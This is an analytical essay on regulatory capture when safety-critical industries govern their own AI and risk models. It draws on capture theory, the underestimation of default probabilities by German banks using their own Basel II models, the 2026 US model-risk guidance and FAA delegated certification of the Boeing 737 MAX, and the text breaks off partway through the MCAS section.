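# Regulatory capture when safety-critical industries govern their own AI systems

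## What regulatory capture is and how internal governance can lead to it

Regulatory capture occurs when a public rule, or its enforcement, serves an industry against the public interest because the industry has influenced those who make or enforce it. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, broadcasters and banks. It now comes up often in debates on artificial intelligence, and it is especially relevant to safety-critical industries, whose failures can kill people or cause large-scale damage. Companies in these industries control much of the safety of their AI systems through internal governance, which consists of their own policies, committees, tests, audits and sign-offs. External regulation consists of binding rules made and enforced by a public body that the company does not control. Under some conditions, internal governance can shape,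 weaken or replace the external regulation meant to check it.

Much of the oversight of an AI system can rest with the firm that uses it, as a hypothetical but ordinary case shows. An airline trains a model on engine sensor readings to predict when parts will wear out, so that mechanics can replace them on the model's advice instead of at fixed intervals. The airline's data scientists choose the test data and decide what rate of missed faults is acceptable. An internal committee reads their results and approves the model. After launch, the same department watches for errors and decides which are serious enough to report. If the model overlooks cracks in a type of blade that was rare in its training data, the people who built and approved it are the best placed to notice. Whether anyone else checks depends on the regulatory arrangement.

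### How much the regulator leaves to the firm

Prescriptive rules leave companies the least discretion. For example, an aviation authority might require an airline to replace a part after a set number of flight hours, whatever an AI model predicts. An inspector then needs little more than the logbook to check whether the airline complied.

Management-based regulation leaves much more to the firm. The regulator requires the firm to plan and run its own risk controls and then checks the plan, without prescribing the controls. For the airline, this would mean a written procedure for validating, monitoring and withdrawing the model, all open to inspection. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named the approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and contrasted it with two older kinds of rule, those that fix the technology a firm must use and those that fix the result it must reach. Drawing on cases from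 food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they argued that it can work well. They also noted that it entangles the public and private sectors far more than other forms of regulation do, partly because regulators have to step in at several stages of production and partly because "good management" is an ambiguous standard. Coglianese and Lazer's earlier version of the paper (2001) describes the change as a shift of policy discretion from the government to the regulated firm. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call the government a "meta-regulator", which directs organisations to regulate themselves and reserves the power to judge whether they do so adequately.

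Management-based regulation is also a prominent proposal for AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend it over fixed regulatory barriers, which they consider unrealistic for the technology. The reason, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is too varied for a prescriptive approach. If they are right, AI regulators have to start from an arrangement that already gives firms much of the discretion.

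Under delegated approval, the regulator authorises the firm's own employees to certify compliance. An engineer paid by the airline would sign off the maintenance model on the regulator's behalf. American aviation has long relied partly on this arrangement, including to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. Under a management-based regime, by contrast, a public official still judges the firm's plan.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator's supervision. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates American brokerage firms and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under pure self-regulation, there is no public supervisor, so the airline's committee makes the final decision about the model, at least until an accident leads to a court case. Industries mix these arrangements,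 and a single aircraft may have one part that is replaced on a prescribed schedule and another that an employee approved under delegated authority.

### What counts as capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study based on interviews with AI policy experts, Wei, Ezell and colleagues set out two conditions for regulatory capture. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers. A bad rule that no company sought is a different kind of policy failure. Lobbying that leads to a good rule is not capture either, and some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

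George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which concerns rules that are too strong. He argued that the state has coercive powers to tax, forbid and license, and that an industry can raise its profits if it gets the use of them. As a rule, he wrote, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or price-fixing.

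Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he used American oil import quotas to explain why. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Refiners still had reason to prefer the quotas, because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Stigler argued that voters do not stop such schemes because voting on each issue would be too expensive, so they have to leave the decision to representatives with wide discretion.

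Stigler's statistical test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways most on short hauls. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser in states where the average rail haul was longer, and also where farmers had more trucks and where the roads were better. Together these variables explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result fits railway influence, though better roads are also a public-interest reason to allow heavier trucks. An essay in ProMarket notes that Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of evidence. It adds that in the 1970s and early 1980s the United States abolished much of its control over entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications, which is hard to explain if incumbents control the regulator.

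Later work widened the concept to include rules that are too weak. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Under this definition, firms may also capture regulation by obtaining laxer rules or weak enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this form. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI governance still use the term in its older sense, for incumbents who support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. In that sense, a developer talking a regulator out of a testing requirement would not count as capture.

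Internal governance could lead to either form of capture. If regulators make a large company's elaborate testing programme compulsory for all, small rivals may be unable to afford it. Officials may also conclude from the company's programme that they need no tests of their own.

Capture also varies in degree. It is weak, in Carpenter and Moss's terms, when industry influence reduces the value of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation at all. It is strong when the public would do better with none, or with a complete replacement. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this as a simple inequality. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture causes, and η for the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

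B − K − C < η,

in other words when C exceeds B − K − η. If the benefits are 100, the costs 40 and η is zero, influence that destroys 20 units of benefit is weak capture and influence that destroys 70 is strong.

The inequality measures harm to the public, not how deeply industry has penetrated the agency. Officials could try to please the industry in everything and still leave the public better off than with no regulation. Moss and Carpenter, drawing mostly on American agencies, suspect that strong capture is quite rare and conclude that repairing regulation usually makes more sense than abolishing it. But the label "weak" can mislead in aviation or nuclear power. Regulation there prevents catastrophes, so B is very large, and capture that counts as weak may still result in many deaths.

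### From internal governance to capture

Internal governance by itself meets neither condition for capture. When the airline's committee approves its model, it does not change a public rule or influence an official. An inspectorate would also struggle to do without the committee, which knows the engines, the data and the mechanics' habits. Management-based regulation is designed to use that knowledge.

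The risk arises when public authority begins to lean on private controls. A regulator that cannot say what good management of a predictive model looks like will be tempted to accept the firm's answer, and the firm has money riding on the answer. There are five main routes from this position to capture:

- The regulator depends on the firm's knowledge, and sees the risk only through the data, models and tests that the firm supplies.
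- Delegated approval places a public decision with employees whose pay and prospects depend on the firm.
- Company practice becomes the public standard, because the firms' own procedures are the most finished text available when officials start to draft.
- Voluntary measures forestall law by reducing the demand for binding rules.
- Regulators and firms share careers and assumptions, until officials sincerely take the industry's idea of an acceptable risk for the public's.

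Any of these can happen to some extent without the regulator being captured. Moss and Carpenter describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's analysis of fields so complex that regulators must rely on businesses for specialised information. Industry can use this reliance to its advantage, but the public may still be better off than under a ban or no regulation.

Shared assumptions make capture harder to define. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators adopt an industry's worldview and come to believe that they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if firms deliberately set out to shape the intellectual climate for their own benefit. Their definition would exclude an official who absorbed the industry's outlook over twenty years of friendly meetings without anyone planning it, although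 the effect on safety could be identical. They concede that their standard may miss real cases, but they consider false accusations of capture the more common error at present. The concession matters for internal governance because much of its influence may come from habit and convenience rather than a deliberate campaign.

### How to prove a charge of capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture must meet three requirements. They must give an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it wrong. They must show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They must also provide evidence that the industry deliberately pursued this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one possible benchmark for the public interest is the intent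 of the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

Suppose the aviation authority drops fixed replacement intervals for airlines that use predictive models, and cracks then go unnoticed. To show capture, a critic would need to establish what level of safety the law requires, show that the new rule falls short of it, and find meeting notes, drafts or testimony that tie the change to pressure from the airlines. The airlines' savings would prove little, because a good rule might have saved them money too. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, find that across several generations of research, many studies show agency decisions matching industry's wishes, but few can rule out other reasons, such as an overlap between public and private interests.

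Some well-known evidence of regulatory capture is weak. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to favor the railways' view more as it aged. Scholars have long quoted the letter as a sign of early capture, but it is only one interested observer's prediction. Another standard example is the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927. Historians commonly attribute it to the quiet influence of established broadcasters, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

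Lack of money can produce the same outcome as capture. An authority with two engineers who understand machine learning will accept the airline's validation report because it cannot repeat the tests. Lack of legal power can have the same effect, if the statute covers engine parts but omits the software that schedules their replacement. Officials can also make mistakes, such as testing the model carefully on data that do not contain the fault. In each case the airline avoids a cost and the public bears a risk, even though no one has influenced the authority. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* identifies procedural burden as another cause. Congress, presidents and courts have imposed dozens of new requirements on American agencies, so agencies may be ineffective even when their staff are committed to the public interest. Conflicting mandates are another possible cause.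 After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a symbol of capture. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency found that industry influence was real, but also that voters and legislators had pushed the agency in a pro-industry direction and given it potentially incompatible aims.

These explanations do not always rule out capture. An agency may be poor because the industry lobbied the legislature to cut its budget. If the evidence supports a finding of capture in that case, it is the legislature that has been captured. The right remedy depends on the cause. More inspectors would help an agency that is only short of staff, but would do much less for one whose leaders already see the risk as the industry does.

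In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, Coglianese points out that what people see as capture depends on their definitions, their values and their assumptions about what would otherwise have happened, so even careful observers will sometimes disagree. Accusations alone are therefore poor evidence. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, Yackee (2022) argues that those who lose a regulatory contest apply the label differently from those who win. Companies also use the label, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate complaints about the capture of AI policy are sincere.

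## When the regulator depends on the firm's knowledge and models

Policy can drift towards what an industry wants without anyone pressuring officials, if the regulator knows only what the firm's own work reveals. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, McCarty (2017) built a formal model of this situation. A legislature decides whether to give an agency the power to regulate, the agency sets policy, and a firm (or an industry acting as one) is subject to that policy. The firm knows what different policies would do in practice. The agency does not, and it has great difficulty developing its own expertise, so it can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. McCarty's main result is that the more complex the field, the closer policy comes to what the firm wants.

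A stripped-down example, far simpler than McCarty's model, shows how this can happen. Score outcomes from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more safety at a higher cost to the firm. The firm wants a 2 and the agency wants a 6. The firm has developed a set of controls and knows what score they will deliver. The agency can accept those controls or write a rule of its own. It would aim its own rule at 6, but because it understands the technology poorly, the rule would typically land some distance σ above or below the target. Suppose the agency counts the harm of a miss as the square of its size. Controls that deliver a score of x then cost it (6 − x)², while its own rule costs it σ² on average, so it accepts any x that falls short of 6 by no more than σ. The firm can work this out too, and offers the lowest score that the agency will accept:

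x = 6 − σ, or 2 if that is higher.

In a field the agency understands well, with σ = 1, the outcome is 5. With σ = 3, it is 3. Once σ reaches 4, the outcome is 2, which the firm would have chosen with no regulator, so the legislature has gained nothing by creating the agency. Nobody in the example lies, lobbies or takes a bribe, and the agency always makes the best choice open to it.

If the agency buys expertise that cuts σ from 4 to 1, the outcome rises from 2 to 5, even though the agency still accepts the firm's controls and never issues its own rule. The expertise helps because it makes the agency's threat to refuse those controls credible. Budget reviewers who checked how often the agency had used its experts to write rules would find them idle and might recommend cutting them.

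McCarty's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the agency has no independent way to learn, which is truer of some industries than of others. An agency can hire specialists, although an aviation regulator has to compete for them with the manufacturers it oversees. It can pay consultants, although many of them also earn fees from the industry. It can also compare firms' results. If five airlines use five different models to schedule maintenance, the agency will learn things from the comparison that no single airline would tell it. It loses this source of information when an industry agrees on one approach and presents it jointly.

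The model's second result complicates the case for a tougher agency. When the agency's preferences differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears the agency will expropriate the investment. Suppose an airline spends heavily to find out which engine faults its model misses. If the authority uses the findings to impose a stricter and more expensive rule, the research has left the airline worse off, and it may choose not to do such research again. An agency closer to the industry's views would give the airline less reason to hold back, so a legislature that cares about safety might want a fairly sympathetic regulator. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, describes a related trade-off. Firms produce information partly because they hope to influence regulation with it, so shutting out their influence also deprives the public of some of that information.

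Weber (2012), in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, uses the term "complexity capture" for the condition of financial regulators who rely in good faith on what the industry tells them. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would count as capture only if a firm deliberately exploited the agency's ignorance, for example by offering weak controls that it knew the agency could not refuse.

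After the financial crisis of 2007, the United States chose to rely largely on regulators' expertise. According to McCarty's *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), some reformers wanted to break up large banks or restrict what they could sell, while opponents of intervention thought a government-led restructuring would be futile or harmful. The Dodd-Frank Act took the middle position, leaving the industry's basic structure alone but giving regulators more capacity and power to monitor it.

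### Banks that calculate their own requirements

In bank lending, anyone with the data can measure what happens when a regulator relies on firms' models by comparing a bank's forecast of defaults with the defaults that followed. The forecasts matter for capital, the funding that comes from a bank's owners and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, first tied capital requirements to risk in 1988. It sorted assets into a few classes with fixed risk weights. An unsecured company loan had a weight of 100%, and the bank had to hold capital worth 8% of the weighted amount. Critics soon pointed out that a bank could earn more interest by choosing the riskiest loans within a class, without having to hold more capital.

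The Basel II standard, which took effect in Germany in 2007, offered banks an alternative called the internal ratings-based approach. The bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. For a loan to a large company, the requirement as a share of the loan is

LGD × [Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment.

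Here PD is the probability of default, LGD (loss given default) is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. R expresses how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The bank does not choose R, which follows from the PD:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50)).

The term that begins with Φ gives the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula then subtracts PD, the share who default in an average year, because banks are supposed to cover those losses from interest income and provisions.

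Suppose a loan has an LGD of 45%, the standard value for banks that estimate only the PD. If the bank reports a PD of 2%, R is 0.164 and the bad-year default rate is 19.0%. Subtracting 2% and multiplying by 45% gives a capital requirement of 7.7% of the loan. If the bank reports 1%, R is 0.193, the bad-year default rate is 14.0% and the requirement is 5.9%. The maturity adjustment for a two-and-a-half-year loan raises the requirements to 9.2% and 7.4%. By halving its estimate, the bank can hold about €1.8 million less capital for every €100 million it lends, although the borrowers are just as risky.

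German supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it to set capital, and delayed approval when they were not satisfied. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring credit risk. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match what happened. But many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisors did not have enough staff to examine all the models at once.

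### What happened to the estimates

Regulators approved banks' models one portfolio at a time, over up to five years. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this staggered timetable to isolate the effect of the rule. During the transition, the same bank had to report a probability of default (PD) both for loans in approved portfolios, where a lower PD reduced required capital, and for loans still under fixed weights, where the PD did not affect capital. The data came from the credit register of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and covered loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had opted to use their own models.

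In the approved portfolios, where lower predictions reduced the capital they had to hold, these banks predicted on average that 1.8% of borrowers would default within a year, but 2.6% did. In the portfolios under fixed weights, where lower predictions did not have this effect, they predicted that 2.6% would default, and 2.2% did.

The recession explains part of the error. Models fitted to past data tend to predict too few defaults in a downturn, and the shortfall in the approved portfolios shrank from 1.5 percentage points in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010 as the economy recovered. But the difference between the two kinds of portfolio stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 points in every year, which the recession does not explain. Behn and colleagues also compared PDs for the same company in the same year, which should be similar across banks because a PD describes the borrower and not the loan. Those in approved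 portfolios were 22 to 29% lower, so different customers do not fully explain the difference either.

The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in a low PD saves much more capital than an equal cut in a high one. The underestimates followed the same pattern. The table divides the loans in approved portfolios into four groups with equal numbers of loans. For each group, it shows the capital required on an unsecured €100 loan, first using the PD the banks reported and then using the actual default rate.

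| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of the average reported PD | Capital using reported PD | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across the sample, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more for the unsecured part of these portfolios, if the calculation had used actual defaults. The supposedly safest loans accounted for €24.4 billion of that. The total is a rough estimate because it puts average default rates into a nonlinear formula, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

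Banks with little capital to spare, which had more to gain from low estimates, also gave a lower probability of default than well-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. Among the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. The recession and the general difficulty of forecasting affected all the banks, so they can't easily explain the difference.

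The study found the problem mainly in new loans. Banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. The study found no sign that banks rewrote their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio gained approval, which supervisors would probably have noticed. One possible explanation for the gap in new loans is that PD models use some information that requires judgement, such as the quality of a company's management. A loan officer who hears of trouble at a customer has less reason to record it when doing so raises the bank's capital requirement. If this happened, the information going into the model could have got worse while the approved model stayed formally unchanged.

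Interest rates suggest that the banks knew their PD estimates were too low. They charged an average of 8.8% in approved portfolios and 7.9% in the others, and the difference persisted for loans to the same company in the same year. A lender that believed the lower PD would have little reason to charge more. This evidence is weaker than the default figures because the credit register does not record interest rates. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

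They cite three papers that confirm their findings in other settings. One of them, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, concerns the risk that banks report on their trading books, the securities and derivatives they hold to trade. The problem therefore extends beyond German company loans and estimates of default.

The gains went to large banks. Those that used their own models had average assets of €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the rest, because only a large bank could spread the cost of building the models and getting them approved. After the reform, they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the smaller banks. Behn and colleagues show that capital fell below the level regulators had intended, which left the banks less able to absorb losses. They do not claim to show that the reform left society worse off overall, and some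 borrowers presumably benefited from the extra credit.

### Gaming a rule and capturing it

The German evidence by itself shows banks gaming a rule. They changed the numbers they put into the formula, while the formula and the officials' aims stayed the same. Capture requires influence on the people who make or enforce the rule, and Behn and colleagues say they have no evidence of it. Their results are consistent with either captured or naive supervisors. The advantage large banks gained over small ones looks like the kind of protection Stigler described, but among banks that used their own models, the larger ones understated PDs less.

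Honest supervisors could easily have missed the problem. They assessed models one at a time, so each assessment rested on far fewer defaults than the study had, and they could not see the interest rates that exposed the banks. It takes years of data to show that a model is biased and that its errors are not just chance. Later speeches by central bankers count against the other possibility, that supervisors noticed the low estimates and tolerated them to encourage lending. Jens Weidmann, then head of the Bundesbank, said in 2014 that the flaws of the risk-based approach needed correcting and that the Basel Committee aimed to curtail banks' leeway in weighting risk.

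The banks may even have acted in good faith. Suppose five banks honestly assess a company and the one with the most optimistic model offers the best terms. That bank makes the loan, and its estimate enters the register. Risk estimates on new loans would then be too low even though no bank had deliberately lowered its figures. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened to some extent, but they think the higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew their estimates were too low. They also considered whether supervisors had made the models too rigid by discouraging banks from overriding them. Banks that could estimate more of the inputs themselves, including the loss given default, had lower risk weights and higher losses. More freedom therefore seems unlikely to have helped, although the sample was too small for a firm statistical test.

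The case fits McCarty's model only partly. The supervisors depended on the banks' models, and the outcome moved towards what the banks wanted. But the Bundesbank collected the loan data as part of its supervisory work, so the authorities already held much of the information that exposed the underestimates. They lacked a comparison across all the banks and several years. No bank could have made that comparison, because none could see the others' loans. A regulator that pools firms' results can therefore learn things about their models that the firms do not know.

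To argue that the finding shows capture, a critic would have to examine why the Basel Committee let banks use their own models in the first place, or later attempts to block the repair. On the first point, Calabria, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that special interests have the most influence when an issue is so complex that regulators need the industry's help to understand it, and he recommends simpler rules. This general argument is a reason to be suspicious of complicated capital standards, but it is not evidence about how the committee reached its decision.

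The final Basel III package of 2017 addressed this problem. It set minimum values for the PDs that banks may use and gave more detailed instructions for estimating them. It also introduced an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total requirement. The committee set the floor at 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard approach would give. For a bank that held only unsecured company loans with a weight of 100%, the floor would be €5.80 of capital per €100 of loans. In the table's safest group, the banks' own PDs produced €1.90 per €100 and actual defaults implied €6.10, so the floor would have closed most of the gap.

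A regulator can apply a floor without understanding the bank's model, so a floor is useful when the regulator cannot win an argument about parameters. But it also binds a bank whose loans really are as safe as its model says, which brings back some of the old incentive to pick riskier loans. Behn and colleagues support limits of this kind. They doubt that more supervisors, or models written by supervisors, would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their behaviour to any model that determined their capital. The European Central Bank also tried closer inspection, in a review of internal models that began in 2017 and involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

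Behn and colleagues wrote in 2021 that major jurisdictions had yet to implement the Basel III reforms and that bank lobby groups were strongly opposing them. Lobbying against a floor is an attempt to influence policymakers, whereas underreporting a probability of default is not. If the lobbying led a government to weaken the floor against the public interest, it would be a case of capture rather than gaming.

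### Supervising the AI models that banks use

Banks can now use machine learning to predict which borrowers will default. For most of the past fifteen years, the main American guidance on how banks should control such models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance.

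The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its principles apply to conventional machine learning, such as a model that scores loan applications. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. Under the guidance, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for these systems.

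This is a light-touch form of management-based regulation. The bank should check that a model's design, assumptions and data make sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it. It should also subject the model to "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts with the skill, independence and standing in the organisation to get things changed. These experts are usually the bank's employees or contractors. A supervisor who reads their report is in much the same position as McCarty's agency, and learns about the model by watching the bank regulate itself.

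The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. Regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of models. But an examiner who could once point to a departure from the guidance may now have to argue that a practice is unsafe, which requires more knowledge of the model. The guidance also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validating it, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limits and considers extra controls. It puts the rigour of a validation above the organisational structure of the bank's risk function. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's note, describes this as a more flexible approach to the independence of validators.

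Under the guidance, a bank should understand and validate models from outside suppliers, but a supplier may withhold the code, data or methods. The supervisor then relies on a bank that itself relies on the supplier.

Nothing in the documents shows that banks pushed the regulators away from the public interest, so it would be premature to call the revision capture. The regulators attribute it to supervisory experience, advances in modelling and industry feedback. Banks can use feedback to influence regulators, but a bank that complained of pointless paperwork under the old guidance could also have been right. There are also good reasons not to write detailed standards for a technology that may look different in a year. Still, the revision leaves American banks with the most discretion over the newest AI systems, which are probably also the ones that supervisors understand least. McCarty's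 model suggests that outcomes for these systems will follow the banks' preferences most closely.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still being planned in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA. Supervisors would learn more from banks' answers, but those answers would come from the firms whose systems are in question. The German case suggests also asking for outcomes, in a form that lets supervisors compare banks.

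### Expertise that regulators and firms produce together

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg object to how this argument treats knowledge. *Beyond regulatory capture* begins from the same problem as McCarty. Industries such as oil production, aviation and nuclear power create risks that are widely spread and far in the future, so firms tend to ignore them, and the knowledge needed to regulate these risks often exists only inside the firms. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that most studies of capture then treat expertise as created outside politics and therefore capable of being politically neutral. On that view, the regulator lacks neutral knowledge that the firms have, and the solution is to acquire some.

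Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg draw instead on science and technology studies, which examines how social and political circumstances shape knowledge. They argue that expertise reflects values, depends on relationships between people, and develops within the political process it is supposed to inform. They study the standards that protect the American electricity grid from cyberattack. An industry-based body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, develops these standards, and a federal commission approves them or sends them back. Running a grid and defending a computer network take different skills, and deciding which systems are critical enough to protect involves judging whose losses matter. An agency could not have settled such questions by hiring a neutral expert in grid security, because setting the standards helped determine what such an expert would need to know.

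The history of bank models supports part of this. Basel II was meant to improve how banks managed risk as well as to set their capital requirements, and a bank that wanted approval to use its own models had to build an extensive system for estimating defaults. The regulation therefore helped create the expertise that supervisors then depended on. But when a bank's estimate of the probability of default determines its capital requirement as well as the price of a loan, the estimate is partly a claim made to a supervisor, and the German banks' estimates became less accurate when used this way.

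If Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg are right, giving an agency its own experts is still useful, but it will not produce a neutral view of the risk. Engineers who trained in the industry may bring its assumptions, and security specialists from outside may not know what a power company can do without causing a blackout. The agency would also need people who disagree about what the risk is, and a procedure for settling the disagreement. Without a neutral view, capture is harder to identify, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires a definition of the public interest that does not come from the industry's experts.

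But the objection has less force where results come in quickly and in large numbers. Whatever values went into a bank's model, the researchers could check its predictions against the outcomes of thousands of loans, a test the banks had not designed. The predicted default rate was 1.8%, and the actual rate was 2.6%. This test is weakest for the safest borrowers, who default so rarely that a supervisor may wait years to learn whether an estimate of 0.05% should have been 0.5%. The German banks' estimates were least accurate for these borrowers. Successful attacks on a national grid are rarer still, so an agency that doubts a power company's estimate of the danger has to contest the assumptions behind it, usually without a long enough record of past attacks to show who is right.

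## When the regulator lets the firm's own staff approve the product

German supervisors relied on the banks' own estimates, but a public official still decided whether each bank could use its model. In American aircraft certification, the manufacturer's employees make many of the equivalent decisions on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has delegated work this way for more than fifty years, and most other aviation authorities do too. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

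### How the delegation works

The present arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and took full effect in 2009. A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, and agrees with the FAA on which rules apply. Because the 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected.

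The manufacturer then writes certification plans setting out how it will show that it meets each rule. The FAA keeps some of the work for its own engineers and passes the rest to the manufacturer's ODA unit. For a delegated item, the company's designers produce the evidence, and an authorised representative, also a company employee, decides whether it meets the rule. The FAA should then review the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, before it issues the certificate. Company employees therefore both show and judge compliance for delegated items, although in principle the FAA is the judge.

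Boeing paid and supervised its roughly 1,500 authorised representatives and, under ODA, also appointed them. Under the older system, the FAA had appointed representatives individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. An engineer who worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He believed this check no longer existed.

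ODA also put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly because the FAA wanted its experts to receive fewer questions. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, raised concerns about the effect on communication. It found that a representative with a problem first had to try to solve it within the unit. Representatives could contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of its documented methods, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

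The FAA aims to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever is new or critical to safety, but its share can shrink as a project goes on. In 2013, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the Boeing 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, which left the FAA with 12, down from 59. These counts don't show how much each task mattered, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA first kept and later delegated safety documents for the flight-control software known as MCAS.

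### MCAS from first design to the crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

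Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. The safety assessment rated one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", a category that allows no more than about one occurrence in ten million flight hours. Boeing met the target by multiplying two probabilities:

P(MCAS fails) × P(aircraft is in the relevant part of its flight envelope) ≤ 10⁻⁷.

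The flight envelope is the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly. Boeing set the second probability at 10⁻³, so the first could be as high as 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this calculation.

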